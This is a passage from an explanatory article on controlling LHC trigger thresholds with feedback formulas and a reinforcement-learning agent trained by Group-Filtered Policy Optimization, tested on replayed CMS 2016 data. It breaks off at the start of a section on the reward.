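# Reinforcement learning for trigger thresholds at the Large Hadron Collider: the Group-Filtered Policy Optimization method

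## What the LHC trigger does and what the new method changes

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, where two beams of protons travel in opposite directions and collide inside large detectors. The experiments can store only a tiny share of these collisions, so an automatic filter called the trigger decides in real time which ones to record. Those it rejects are lost permanently. In June 2026 a team from the University of Chicago, the University of Michigan and Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory, used Group-Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) to train an agent that keeps adjusting the trigger's cut-offs. The aim is to keep the rate of accepted collisions within fixed limits as conditions in the machine change. GFPO trains an AI system by trial and reward, and Microsoft researchers devised it in 2025 for language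 models.

### Two stages of selection

The protons travel in bunches, which can cross every 25 nanoseconds. The familiar figure of 40 million crossings a second is a maximum, because some slots in the beams stay empty. The highest average is almost 30 million, according to *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment* (2024) by the CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the two general-purpose detectors (ATLAS is the other). Dozens of proton pairs collide in each crossing, an overlap physicists call pileup. At CMS it averaged 57 in 2024, according to the collaboration's *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026). This makes well over a billion proton collisions a second, but the trigger cannot select them individually. It keeps or drops a whole crossing, called an event, and physicists who speak of the trigger keeping "a collision" usually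 mean an event.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) estimates that recording every event would produce roughly 40 terabytes of data a second. Both experiments reduce this amount in two steps.

The first step, the Level-1 trigger, runs on custom electronics. It uses coarse readings from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and from the muon detectors, and has about 4 microseconds per event at CMS and less than 2.5 at ATLAS. A crossing occurs every 25 nanoseconds, so about 160 more can follow while the CMS electronics process one. The electronics therefore have to work on many crossings at once, each at a different stage, with fixed timing. Level-1 passes on about 100,000 events per second (100 kHz; CMS has recently reached 110). This is a hard limit set by the bandwidth of the detector's readout. Above it, the experiment suffers dead time, when the readout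 is still busy with earlier events and new ones go unrecorded whatever they contain.

The second step, the high-level trigger, is software running on a farm of ordinary processors. It reconstructs each surviving event in more detail, now including the tracks of charged particles. At ATLAS this takes about 600 milliseconds per event on 60,000 processor cores (Cella, 2024, *The ATLAS Run-3 Trigger Menu*), and up to 3,000 fully recorded events a second survive. CMS wrote out about 7,000 a second in a typical 2024 fill, or roughly one crossing in four thousand. The limits at this stage are softer, because buying more processors, disks and tape can raise them.

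### Menus, thresholds and the cost of a bad one

A trigger's menu is the full list of selection rules it applies. An event passes if it satisfies at least one of them. During the LHC's second running period, Run 2 (2015–2018), the CMS Level-1 menu held between 350 and 400 rules, and the high-level menu held about 600. Many of these rules serve calibration and monitoring. Most of those used in physics analyses contain a threshold, a value that some measured quantity must exceed.

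*Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2* (2024), by the CMS Collaboration, lists rules from the 2018 trigger menu. One kept events with an isolated muon whose transverse momentum (the part at right angles to the beam) exceeded 24 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and it accepted about 230 events a second. Another required a total transverse momentum above 1,050 GeV and accepted 16 events a second. This second rule is an H_T trigger, which adds up the transverse momenta of all the jets in an event. A jet is the narrow spray of particles that a quark or gluon leaves behind. The new agent worked on two kinds of trigger, the H_T trigger and an anomaly-detection trigger, which keeps events that a neural network trained on ordinary collisions reconstructs badly.

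Physicists judge a threshold by its background rate, the number of uninteresting events it accepts per second, and its signal efficiency, the share of sought-after events it keeps. They cannot measure signal efficiency directly from the live stream because accepted events come without labels, so they estimate it from simulated collisions or from well-known particle decays that they can identify by other means.

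Lowering a threshold lets through more signal and more background, and the background usually dominates because low-energy collisions are much more common than high-energy ones. If the cut is too loose, ordinary events fill the readout, and the resulting dead time loses good and bad events alike. If the cut is too tight, the trigger discards useful events that no later analysis can recover, and this loss is less obvious. Before 2018, CMS's single-muon triggers typically required more than 20 GeV of transverse momentum, which suited the decays of heavy particles such as the W boson. Muons from the decay of particles containing a bottom quark mostly carry less, so the triggers discarded most of these decays. As a result, CMS had no measurements of certain ratios between decay rates in which other experiments' results had hinted at a departure from theory.

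### Why the right threshold drifts

The LHC runs in fills, in which operators inject the beams, accelerate them and keep them colliding for hours. As the collisions use up protons, pileup falls along with the luminosity, which measures how many collisions the beams can deliver per second. In a representative 2017 fill at CMS, pileup dropped from 48 to 18 over 14.5 hours. The Level-1 rate began near 90 kHz and also fell, leaving up to several tens of kHz of capacity unused by the end. A threshold that suited the start of the fill was by then stricter than necessary.

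The accepted rate falls partly because fewer collisions mean fewer chances of an energetic one. Pileup also affects energy sums, because debris from every overlapping collision lands in the same calorimeter and Level-1, which has no track information, cannot match deposits to collisions. High pileup can therefore push an uninteresting event over the threshold. In *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020), CMS physicists found that the rates of rules requiring a single object grow roughly in line with pileup, while the rates of rules requiring two can grow faster. Rules based on missing transverse momentum (an imbalance that may indicate an invisible particle) are the most sensitive to pileup. A single correction factor would therefore not work for the whole menu.

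*Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (Emami, Tosciri and colleagues, 2026) shows the same decline in CMS run 283408, a long run from 2016. As the run goes on, the average number of collision points per event falls, and the distribution of H_T shifts towards lower values and changes shape. The real collisions used to test the new agent came from this run.

A 2016 run probably overstates how much the beams' decay moved the right threshold in the LHC's last years. Operators learned to hold the luminosity flat by slightly defocusing or separating the beams at the start of a fill and bringing them back together as they weakened. During this levelling, the beams' decay hardly changes the right threshold. Levelling typically lasted six hours in 2023, and the ATLAS Collaboration planned for as many as ten in *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024). The average output of ATLAS's high-level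 trigger was about two thirds of its peak in Run 2, but almost equal to the peak with long levelling.

Other disturbances occur at unpredictable times. In 2017, gas frozen inside the beam pipe repeatedly forced operators to dump the beams, so in September they switched to a different pattern of bunches. The new pattern had fewer colliding bunches but more collisions per crossing, and average pileup at CMS rose from 31 to 42. In 2024, CMS added a recovery step to its trigger software because of a problem in the innermost part of its tracker. Such changes affect what passes a given threshold, and a schedule based on the normal decay of the beams does not account for them.

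### How ATLAS and CMS adjust their menus

*Learning to Trigger* (Ding, Emami and colleagues, 2026), which applies GFPO to the trigger, starts from the premise that trigger menus are "largely static" and hand-tuned. Emami and colleagues call them "effectively static" and add that changes to complex selection rules can take weeks or months to assess and put in place. The experiments' own accounts support part of this.

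Designing a menu is slow, manual work. CMS physicists choose Level-1 thresholds by running candidate rules over simulated or previously recorded events until the estimated total rate is below 100 kHz. ATLAS tests each new version of its trigger software on about a million specially recorded events before using it. ATLAS based its menu on the luminosity expected for each year. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) describes adjustments in 2016 and 2017 as luminosity rose, and a 2018 menu that mostly added to the previous one. CMS changed menus more often, using about a dozen high-level menus a year between 2016 and 2018.

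The usual way to adjust the trigger during a fill is with prescales. A prescale of N keeps only one in every N events that satisfy a rule. CMS groups prescales into "prescale columns", each holding one value for every Level-1 rule in the menu, and moves from one column to the next as the beams weaken. According to *The CMS trigger system* (2016), by 2011 and 2012 the collaboration already preferred a few Level-1 menus a year with many columns to a new menu for each change in the machine. ATLAS does much the same but selects these events at random, giving each a 1/N chance of being kept.

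A prescale discards events regardless of their content, so it cuts signal and background in equal proportion, whereas a threshold discriminates between them. For this reason CMS leaves most of the rules behind its physics analyses at a prescale of one in every column, and mainly changes the prescales of calibration and monitoring rules. If only those prescales changed during a fill, "largely static" would be a fair description of the thresholds that matter.

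But both experiments also switch on looser rules as capacity frees up. Late in a fill, ATLAS enables Level-1 triggers with lower thresholds to catch decays of particles containing bottom quarks. In a typical run from 2022, the collaboration identifies three moments when such changes raised the output. Switching on a second copy of a rule with a lower cut has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

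CMS went furthest in 2018, when it built a muon trigger to collect bottom-quark decays. The trigger's threshold dropped in five steps during each fill, timed to keep the total Level-1 rate close to 90 kHz. The settings below are for a typical fill and come from *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment*. Luminosity is in units of 10³⁴ per square centimetre per second, and purity is the estimated share of events passing the high-level trigger that contained a pair of bottom quarks.

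| Luminosity at which the step begins | Pileup | Level-1 muon threshold (GeV) | Peak Level-1 rate of this trigger (kHz) | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 45.9 | 12 | 20 | 92% |
| 1.5 | 42.8 | 10 | 30 | 87% |
| 1.3 | 35.1 | 9 | 32 | 86% |
| 1.1 | 29.7 | 8 | 43 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 24.3 | 7 | 53 | 59% |

From the top row to the bottom, the luminosity falls by almost half, yet the trigger rate more than doubles, which shows how steeply background grows as a threshold drops. CMS loosened the high-level cuts at the same time. It recorded about 12 billion events through this programme that year, of which about 9 billion contained a bottom-quark pair. The signal efficiency was only about 0.2 percent for events with a suitable muon decay, but this was ample because the process is so common. Dead time stayed below about 1 percent.

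The premise holds for the main thresholds but not for everything that happens in a fill. ATLAS has kept its requirement for a single isolated electron or muon around 25 GeV across two running periods, partly so that physicists can analyse the two data sets together. Yuxin Chen, the Chicago computer scientist who leads the machine-learning side of the project, says in an interview with Castel (2026), in *Forty Million Collisions a Second*, that experts retune the system by hand "between runs". They do, but the configuration also changes several times during a run.

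Current practice lacks feedback. In 2018, CMS changed its trigger settings in steps, following a schedule that physicists had planned in advance based on luminosity. After each step the Level-1 rate jumped to about 90 kHz, then fell until the next one. The schedule would not react to a change in background that luminosity doesn't reflect, so somebody would have to intervene. Both experiments keep stricter rules ready for that case (about 100 of the 150 unprescaled rules in the CMS Level-1 menu at the end of 2018 were such contingency rules), but these are also set in advance. A controller that measures the accepted rate and corrects the threshold every few moments could keep the rate from falling between steps and respond to unexpected changes. However, it could improve much less on a well-planned schedule than on a threshold that never moves.

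### Reinforcement learning and what is new

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make repeated decisions. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a number, the reward, that scores the result. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The main difference from training on labelled examples is that nobody has to supply the correct action. For the trigger, the observation is a summary of recent events together with the current threshold and the background rate it produced. The action moves the threshold up or down by a small step. The reward is higher when the background rate is within a tolerance band around its target and when the signal efficiency is good, and large moves reduce it slightly.

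The agent outputs only a change in the threshold, which sets how strict the trigger will be for the next block of events. The existing rule then accepts or rejects each event as before. Neural networks that help separate signal from background within individual events are a different, older use of AI in the trigger, and have long run in the real system. CMS physicists put deep-learning algorithms for identifying jets from bottom quarks into the high-level trigger during Run 2, and *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* describes the more capable network that replaced them for the 2022 to 2024 data.

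Automatic threshold adjustment also predates GFPO. An earlier project led by the Michigan doctoral student Shaghayegh Emami, whose team overlapped heavily with the GFPO team, proposed a "self-driving trigger" in which a controller regularly receives a record of recent trigger decisions and sends back updated rules. Emami and colleagues showed on simulated and recorded collisions that a simple feedback formula could adjust the thresholds. Chen told Castel that this project established the vision, and that the new paper is about which learning algorithm people can trust to carry it out. Zixin Ding, then Chen's doctoral student, drove the new work, and David Miller leads the physics side at Chicago.

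The new method replaces the formula with a learned policy, trained with Group-Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO). Chen's group took GFPO from *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, August 2025), a Microsoft Research paper about shortening language models' reasoning. GFPO samples a group of candidate answers, filters them, and learns only from those that remain. In the trigger version, the candidates are threshold changes, and the filter favours those that would keep the background rate within its band.

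Ding and colleagues posted their paper, which was also in the programme of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), on 22 June 2026. The abstract in the conference programme gives smaller gains on real collisions than the posted version. Castel's interview with Chen, dated 3 November, brought the work to a wider audience.

*Learning to Trigger* reports what is, to the team's knowledge, the first demonstration of trigger control by reinforcement learning on real LHC collision data. The agent trained on simulated events and was then tested on stored events from Run 283408, where it kept the rate in bounds for more of the time than simpler controllers did. It did not set thresholds on a working detector. A live trial could not have followed soon, because the LHC's third running period ended on 29 June, a week after the paper came out, and CMS expects to record its next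 collisions in 2030. By then, according to CERN, each crossing will produce between 140 and 200 proton collisions, and both ATLAS and CMS will have completely replaced their trigger systems.

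## Replaying a recorded run and holding the rate with simple feedback

A wrong threshold on a working trigger loses collisions permanently, so Emami and colleagues tested their controllers on events that CMS had already recorded and made public. Their test bench plays back a 2016 run in the order the events occurred. After each batch, the controller can change the threshold, and the program counts how many events would have passed. The first controller they tried was a short feedback formula from control engineering. *Learning to Trigger* later tested its learned agent on the same run, so the limits of this data also apply to that agent's results.

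### Run 283408

A run is a stretch of data-taking during which the detector and trigger settings stay the same. Run 283408, which lasted 16 hours and 28 minutes, is the longest in CMS's public 2016 data. Those data were the most recent large release from either CMS or ATLAS when Emami and colleagues wrote their paper.

Most events that CMS records have already passed the trigger, so they cannot show what a looser threshold would have let in. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* warns that anyone who trains a controller on the experiments' logs has to correct for this. Emami and colleagues avoided the problem by using 1.99 million "zero-bias" events from the run, which CMS records from randomly chosen crossings of filled bunches, whatever the crossings contain. Because no selection rule chose these events, the share of them above any threshold is a fair estimate of the share of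 all crossings that would have passed. The threshold also has no influence on which collisions happen next, so a replay gives the controller the same sequence of conditions it would have met in 2016. The team counted all the zero-bias events as background because rare processes make up a negligible part of them.

The sample contains only about 34 events a second, from a machine with tens of millions of crossings a second. The controller updates the threshold after each batch of 20,000 events. The paper gives the interval as roughly 12 minutes, but its event count and running time give about 10 minutes. The run contains 99 full batches.

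The team converts the share of events accepted into a rate by multiplying it by 40 million crossings a second. The target is to accept 0.25 percent of background events, which gives 100 kHz, the usual Level-1 limit. This figure is nominal, because the real average is at most about 30 million crossings a second, at which the same share would give about 75 kHz. The choice of crossing rate doesn't affect a comparison of two controllers run on the same data.

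### Simulated events in an artificial order

Emami and colleagues developed their controllers on simulated collisions before trying them on real ones. The simulated background consists of ordinary proton collisions under 2016 conditions. These events come in no particular order, but a study of drift needs a time order, so the team sorted them by the number of primary vertices, N_PV, from high to low, and used the position in the sorted list as the time. N_PV counts the separate points at which protons collided and so measures pileup.

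In a real fill, the average pileup falls smoothly, but the number of collisions varies randomly from one crossing to the next. When the average is 20, a typical crossing differs from it by four or five. The team therefore added random noise of this kind before sorting, deliberately making the order imperfect. In the resulting stream, average pileup and H_T decline much as they do in a real run, but nothing else changes over time. In a real detector, the electronic noise and the hardware configuration can also change, so the paper treats the recorded run as the decisive test.

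Two simulated processes serve as the signal. In the first, a pair of top quarks is produced and both decay into jets, which usually leaves several energetic jets in the detector. The second is a hypothetical decay, written h → 4b, in which a Higgs boson turns into two new, lighter particles that each turn into a pair of bottom quarks. The four resulting jets share the energy of a single Higgs boson, so they are less energetic and much harder to tell from background.

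The tests on real data still use simulated signal events. For each recorded event, the program picks signal events at random from those with the same N_PV and checks whether they would pass the current threshold. A "signal efficiency on real data" is therefore the share of simulated signal events that pass a threshold set by real background. If the simulation describes top quarks or Higgs decays poorly, the efficiency will be wrong by an amount this test cannot detect.

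### The two triggers

The H_T trigger's sum includes only jets with transverse momentum above 20 GeV and pseudorapidity η, a measure of the jet's angle to the beam, between −2.5 and 2.5. This excludes jets within about 9 degrees of the beam line. An event with jets of 95, 70, 45 and 15 GeV in this η range has an H_T of 210 GeV, because the last jet is below 20 GeV.

In the team's test samples, the cut that accepted one background event in 400 was 205 GeV for simulation and 227.5 GeV for real data. The 210 GeV event would pass only the first. Real background evidently contains more high-H_T events than the simulation, so the trigger needs a higher cut on real data to reach the same rate. Both cuts are far below the 1,050 GeV of the H_T rule in CMS's 2018 high-level menu. One reason is that each trigger in the test is allotted the entire Level-1 budget, whereas a real menu divides it among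 hundreds of rules.

The anomaly-detection (AD) trigger uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Here the input has 25 numbers: the transverse momentum and two angles for each of up to eight jets, plus N_PV. The network squeezes them into two numbers and expands those back to 25. Training on background events makes it good at rebuilding common patterns and leaves it worse at unusual ones. The anomaly score is the mean squared error of the reconstruction:

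score = (1/25) × Σ (input − reconstructed input)²

The trigger keeps events whose score exceeds the threshold. Emami and colleagues tried compressing events to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers, and settled on two. The smaller networks generally kept more signal at the same background rate, perhaps because a larger one also learns to reproduce detector noise. For the tests on real data, they trained a new network on Run 283876, the second-longest in the release, so that it had never processed an event from Run 283408.

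A live version would need to replace one input, the vertex count, with another measure of pileup. Vertices are reconstructed from the tracks of charged particles, and Level-1 has no tracks.

The two triggers behave very much alike in this test, although in principle they look for different things. At the start of each stream, with the threshold set to accept about one background event in 400, the triggers kept the following shares of signal.

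| Stream | Trigger | Top-quark pairs kept | h → 4b kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated background | H_T | 94.5% | 18.5% |
| Simulated background | AD | 93.3% | 18.9% |
| Run 283408 | H_T | 86.0% | 11.3% |
| Run 283408 | AD | 85.6% | 11.7% |

The AD trigger recovers some signal events below the H_T cut, but just a few percent of signal events pass only the AD trigger. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in LHC Triggers*, an undated poster on an earlier version of the project, Chen, Ding and colleagues expected the two triggers to behave similarly for high-energy signals such as top quarks. They may do so because the AD score depends mostly on jet momenta, which H_T adds up. The AD score cut was 132.6 for the simulated background and 266.5 for the real one. Jet angles span only a few units, so unless the team rescaled the inputs, errors that large must come mostly from the momenta.

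Anomaly triggers of this general type already run on the CMS detector. *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) describes two of them, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which selected more than four billion events in 2024. Almost 740 million of those events would not have passed any other Level-1 rule. CMS runs each algorithm at several fixed thresholds, from very loose to very tight. The collaboration warns that changes in pileup or in the detector's response can alter the distribution of scores, so the algorithms need continuous monitoring and periodic retraining. The drift that Emami and colleagues study is therefore a practical concern for triggers already in use.

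### How much of the variation is chance

Suppose the threshold is exactly right, so that every background event has a 0.25 percent chance of passing. A batch of 20,000 events will then contain 50 accepted events on average, but the actual number will vary. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of typical scatter, is

√(20,000 × 0.0025 × 0.9975) ≈ 7.

Each accepted event stands for 2 kHz (40 million divided by 20,000), so the measured rate scatters by about 14 kHz around its target of 100 kHz. A controller that must choose the threshold before seeing a batch cannot remove this scatter, because it depends on which events happen to arrive in that batch.

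This limits how often the rate can fall inside a tolerance band. For example, the paper's plots mark 90 and 110 kHz, and a 20,000-event batch lands in that range if it contains between 45 and 55 accepted events. With a perfectly centred threshold, this happens about 56 percent of the time, or 48 percent if exactly 90 and exactly 110 kHz count as outside.

Larger batches reduce the scatter but leave fewer chances to adjust. The paper uses batches of 50,000 events when it plots how signal efficiency changes in simulation. The last row below shows roughly what it would take to keep 95 percent of batches in the band.

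| Events per batch | Accepted events expected | Chance scatter of the rate | Batches within 90–110 kHz | Time per batch in Run 283408 | Full batches in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 50 ± 7 | 14 kHz | 56% | 10 min | 99 |
| 50,000 | 125 ± 11 | 9 kHz | 74% | 25 min | 39 |
| 150,000 | 375 ± 19 | 5 kHz | 95% | 74 min | 13 |

The target acceptance matters as much as the batch size. In the earlier poster, the trigger accepted 5 percent of background events and the tolerance band ran from 4.5 to 5.5 percent, the same relative tolerance of 10 percent either way. A batch of 2,500 events contained 125 accepted ones. At the realistic acceptance of 0.25 percent, it takes 50,000 events, 20 times as many, to get the same number.

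Most of this difficulty comes from the public data. At the nominal 40 million crossings a second, a real Level-1 trigger would process 20,000 events in half a millisecond. In one second it would accept about 100,000 events, with a chance scatter of around 0.3 kHz. Emami and colleagues therefore describe the recorded stream as a stand-in for changing conditions, not a faithful model of a live system's speed. The in-band fraction measured on this run depends as much on the batch size and the width of the band as on the controller.

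### What happens to a fixed threshold

For comparison, the team ran both triggers with fixed thresholds. They set each threshold on the first few batches, when pileup is highest, so that the trigger accepted one background event in 400. This is cautious, because a rate that is within the limit at the busiest moment should stay there for the rest of the run. In their 2025 talk *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger*, Chen, Ding and colleagues described the drawback as cuts that are too tight under normal conditions.

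In both the simulated stream and the recorded run, the H_T trigger's rate fell well below 100 kHz as pileup and the stray energy it adds to each event declined. The AD trigger's rate fell similarly, even though its network receives N_PV as an input to account for pileup. The input may have reduced the rate's dependence on pileup, but it did not remove it.

Fewer signal events pass too, since stray energy also helps lift them over the threshold. The effect should be greatest for h → 4b. Fewer than one in five of these events pass even at the start, so the cut runs through the upper end of their H_T distribution, where a small loss of energy pushes many events below it. Most top-quark pairs are well above the cut, so the same loss should remove a smaller share of them.

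### The feedback formula

A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller corrects a setting according to the error it measures. Engineers use such controllers very widely, and the idea is familiar from thermostats and cruise control. Here the error e is the measured background rate minus the target, and the setting is the threshold T. After each batch the controller changes the threshold by

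ΔT = K_p × e + K_d × (e − previous e) + K_I × (sum of all errors so far).

The gains K_p, K_d and K_I set the strength of each term. The proportional term responds to the current error. The derivative term responds to the change in error since the last batch, which can help anticipate a trend or damp an oscillation. The integral term responds to the error accumulated over time. The threshold rises when the rate is too high (e is positive) and falls when the rate is too low.

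Take an H_T threshold of 227.5 GeV, with illustrative gains of 0.2 GeV per kHz for K_p and 0.1 GeV per kHz for K_d, and no integral term. Suppose the previous batch had 53 accepted events, or 106 kHz, and the latest has 44, or 88 kHz. The error has gone from +6 to −12 kHz, a change of −18. The correction is

0.2 × (−12) + 0.1 × (−18) = −2.4 − 1.8 = −4.2 GeV,

and the next batch runs with a threshold of 223.3 GeV.

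This may well have been a mistake. The number of accepted events in two successive batches differs by about 10 through chance alone, so a drop from 53 to 44 is no evidence that conditions have changed. The formula moves the threshold whether the shift is real or random.

### Choosing the gains

Emami and colleagues found the gains by grid search, which means running the controller over the same data with every combination of candidate values and keeping the combination that performs best. Ten values of K_p and ten of K_d would require a hundred replays, which take little compute with a formula this simple. The team had to search separately for each trigger because one threshold is in GeV and the other is in units of anomaly score. Ding (2025), in *RL-Driven Anomaly Detection for Adaptive Trigger Menus at the LHC*, describes the same procedure on simulated background and lists the difficulty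 of tuning the two gains as a drawback of the method.

The search has to balance two kinds of error, because a controller with small gains lags behind the drift, while one with large gains keeps responding to chance. A simplified calculation estimates the size of both errors. It leaves out the derivative term, assumes that the rate responds in proportion to the threshold, and describes the controller by the fraction of the measured error that it tries to remove after each batch. It also assumes that the rate under a fixed threshold would fall by 0.5 kHz per batch, from 100 to about 50 kHz over the run. The results below are for 20,000-event batches. The last column covers chance only, since the lag is too small to change it much.

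| Fraction of the error corrected | Average lag behind the drift | Scatter of the measured rate | Batches within 90–110 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2.5 kHz | 14.9 kHz | 54% |
| One half | 1 kHz | 16.3 kHz | 50% |
| All of it | 0.5 kHz | 20 kHz | 42% |
| (perfectly centred threshold) | 0 | 14.1 kHz | 56% |

Correcting the whole error each time is the worst of the three choices, because it adds the previous batch's random error to each batch's own. When the drift is this slow, a gentle controller, which corrects only part of the error each time, comes within a few percentage points of the best possible result. A more sophisticated controller can therefore improve little under these conditions, unless it replaces a badly tuned one.

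The same figures help to explain why the team simplified the formula to a PD controller. They compared controllers with various gains and dropped the integral term because it had no significant effect. They describe the improvement from the derivative term as relatively modest. They do not analyse the causes, but both results are what one would expect.

The integral term is largely redundant because the formula gives the change in the threshold rather than the threshold itself. In the standard textbook arrangement, the formula sets the controlled quantity directly, and a purely proportional controller can settle with a lasting error, which the integral term removes. Here the threshold is the running total of all past corrections, so the proportional term already adds up past errors. An extra integral term could still remove the steady lag behind a drift, but in the example above that lag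 is only one or two kHz, compared with a chance scatter of 14 kHz.

The derivative term has a different weakness, which is that it responds almost entirely to noise. It depends on the difference between two measurements, and that difference scatters by about 20 kHz, while the real change from one batch to the next is around half a kHz. Both terms might be more useful on a live trigger, where each measurement could draw on far more events.

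### What feedback gained over a fixed menu

With the PD controller, the background rate of both triggers stayed near 100 kHz throughout the simulated stream, while the rate under a fixed threshold drifted down. The same happened on Run 283408. Emami and colleagues write that the controller kept the rate within the desired band and that the remaining fluctuations were mostly statistical. The claim about fluctuations is consistent with the counting calculation. But if the band is 90 to 110 kHz and each rate comes from a single batch of 20,000 events, only the average rate can have stayed within the band, because even a perfect threshold would leave more than 40 percent of batches outside it.

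The controlled triggers recorded up to about 70 percent more signal events than the fixed ones over the whole simulated stream, and up to 25 percent more over the real run. These are the largest gains for any combination of trigger and signal, and they almost certainly belong to h → 4b. The fixed H_T trigger initially kept 94.5 percent of simulated top-quark pairs, and its efficiency over the whole stream would have had to fall below 59 percent to allow a 70 percent gain. The h → 4b efficiency started at 18.5 percent in simulation and 11.3 percent on real data, so a large relative gain there can still be a small absolute one. If the fixed trigger had kept 11 percent of these decays over the whole real run, a 25 percent gain would raise that to about 14 percent.

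The PD controller recorded more signal than the fixed trigger because it lowered the threshold as pileup fell and so kept using the full 100 kHz, part of which the fixed trigger left idle. It did not get better at telling signal from background. The threshold is the only thing a controller can adjust in this trigger, so any two controllers that set the same threshold at a given moment get the same rate and the same efficiency.

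A planned schedule like that of CMS's 2018 muon trigger would have recovered part of this gain without feedback, but the paper does not make that comparison. Its figures of 70 and 25 percent are therefore an upper limit on what automatic feedback adds to a good schedule.

Emami and colleagues do not explain why the gain was much smaller on real data. The artificial ordering may be partly responsible, because it arranges a whole year's spread of pileup into one steady decline, and a single run may not cover the same range. The threshold on real data was also stricter from the start, and the h → 4b efficiency was lower, so the trigger was not quite the same in the two streams.

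The controller's transfer from simulation to real data is more encouraging. The team tuned the gains on simulated events and used them on Run 283408 without retuning. The AD trigger's retrained network produced scores on a different scale, with a cut about twice as high for the same acceptance. If the whole distribution stretched in proportion, a correction of a given size would have had only about half its intended effect. The rate still held, as expected for a feedback loop following a slow drift, because any error left by a weak correction leads to another correction in the same direction.

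This result weakens one of the early arguments for using reinforcement learning instead of a PD controller. In June 2025 Ding said that a PD controller performs poorly if the background distribution changes. Seven months later the team, including Ding, reported that the PD controller had coped with a change from simulated to real background. But they noted that the best gains may vary over time, that effects on different timescales may call for different responses, and that a separate loop for each trigger does not extend naturally to several triggers that share one budget.

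Run 283408 is not enough to judge how serious the first two limits are, because it is a long decline under stable settings, which suits a slow, simple controller. Disturbances that would be harder for such a controller to handle, such as the change of bunch pattern in September 2017, happened between runs or in other years. The team has published its code and data sets, so others could insert a similar sudden jump into the simulated stream and measure how many batches the PD controller needs to recover.

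## Stating threshold control as a reinforcement learning problem

The PD controller uses two numbers, the latest rate error and its change since the previous batch, and is designed only to keep the background rate steady. *Learning to Trigger* gives its agent more information and a second goal, to keep as many signal events as possible. To train such an agent, Ding and colleagues had to define what it observes, what changes it can make and how to score the results. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* gives these definitions as formulas.

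### A decision after every batch

The team treats threshold control as a Markov decision process, the standard framework for reinforcement learning. The state is what the agent observes at each step, and the Markov assumption is that the current state and action contain everything useful for predicting what comes next. A trigger satisfies this assumption only roughly, because the agent cannot observe the beams or a failing detector part directly, only their effects on recent events. The team used the usual remedy of including some history in the state.

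The agent tries to maximize the return, a sum of present and future rewards:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten batches away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

Looking ahead matters less in threshold control than in problems such as chess, where a move can decide the game much later. The threshold does not affect which collisions happen next, so an action affects later batches only by setting the starting point for the next change. That starting point matters only because of the limits on step size and the penalty for moving the threshold. Without them, each batch would be a separate decision, a simpler problem known as a contextual bandit.

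### What the agent observes

The state includes a fixed-length summary of the last K events, built from their trigger scores (H_T or the anomaly score) and vertex counts. It also includes the current threshold, the observed background rate and the last change in the threshold. In the team's own description, the state also contains the previous rate.

With two successive rates, the agent has everything the PD formula uses, so it could learn to imitate that formula. The event summary could let it do better by showing how strongly the rate will respond to a change in threshold. Suppose 50 of 20,000 events exceed an H_T threshold of 227.5 GeV, and 9 more lie between 223.5 and 227.5 GeV. A threshold 4 GeV lower would have accepted 59 events, or 118 kHz. With only 4 events in that interval, the rate would have been 108 kHz. A PD controller with fixed gains makes the same correction in both cases.

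The summary can show this directly only if it covers enough events. At an acceptance of 0.25 percent, 400 events contain one accepted event on average, so K would have to be many thousands to describe the region around the cut. A shorter summary could still track pileup and typical H_T values, and the agent might predict the drift from those.

The current threshold is a riskier input for an agent that trains on simulation. For both triggers, the cut that gave the target rate was higher on real data than in simulation. An agent that had learned to steer towards particular threshold values would therefore choose the wrong thresholds on real data unless the team rescaled those values. An agent that responded mainly to the rate error would transfer more easily, as the PD controller did.

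The state does not include signal efficiency. The team needs simulated signal events to calculate rewards during training, but the trained agent can act without them. Emami and colleagues had instead imagined a live controller that stores a small library of simulated events and uses it to estimate the efficiency of each candidate menu.

### Steps, limits and the cap

The agent chooses its action from a fixed list of threshold changes. An illustrative list for the H_T trigger would be −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4 GeV. The new threshold is

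new c = clip(c + a, c_min, c_max),

where c is the current threshold, a is the chosen step, and "clip" means that the result stops at the lowest or highest allowed value. From 227.5 GeV, a step of −4 leads to 223.5 GeV. If the lowest allowed value were 225 GeV, the threshold would stop there.

A short list of threshold steps makes learning easier, because the agent has fewer options to compare, but it limits precision. Suppose a 1 GeV change in the threshold shifts the rate by 2 kHz. If the smallest step were 5 GeV, neighbouring settings would be 10 kHz apart, and the agent might have to alternate between one that is too loose and one that is too tight. The right steps also depend on the trigger, since anomaly scores have their own scale. The team trains a separate policy for each of the two triggers.

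Another rule limits each threshold change to at most Δc_max in either direction. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* calls this a safety shield and attributes it to operational constraints from the detector's readout bandwidth. Chen told Castel that the project's physicists decided which limits the algorithm had to obey. With a cap of 5 GeV and a rate that changes by 2 kHz per GeV, one bad decision can shift the rate by up to about 10 kHz.

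The name "safety shield" overstates the protection this rule provides, because the rule limits changes in the threshold and not the rate itself. If the background suddenly rises, the rate can leave the tolerance band even when the threshold does not change. The cap then slows the recovery, since a correction of 20 GeV takes at least four batches. The cap is also the same in both directions, although raising the threshold in an overload loses some signal, while lowering it at the wrong moment can cause dead time. A looser cap on upward moves would allow a faster response to overloads, which are the more urgent problem.

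### The reward

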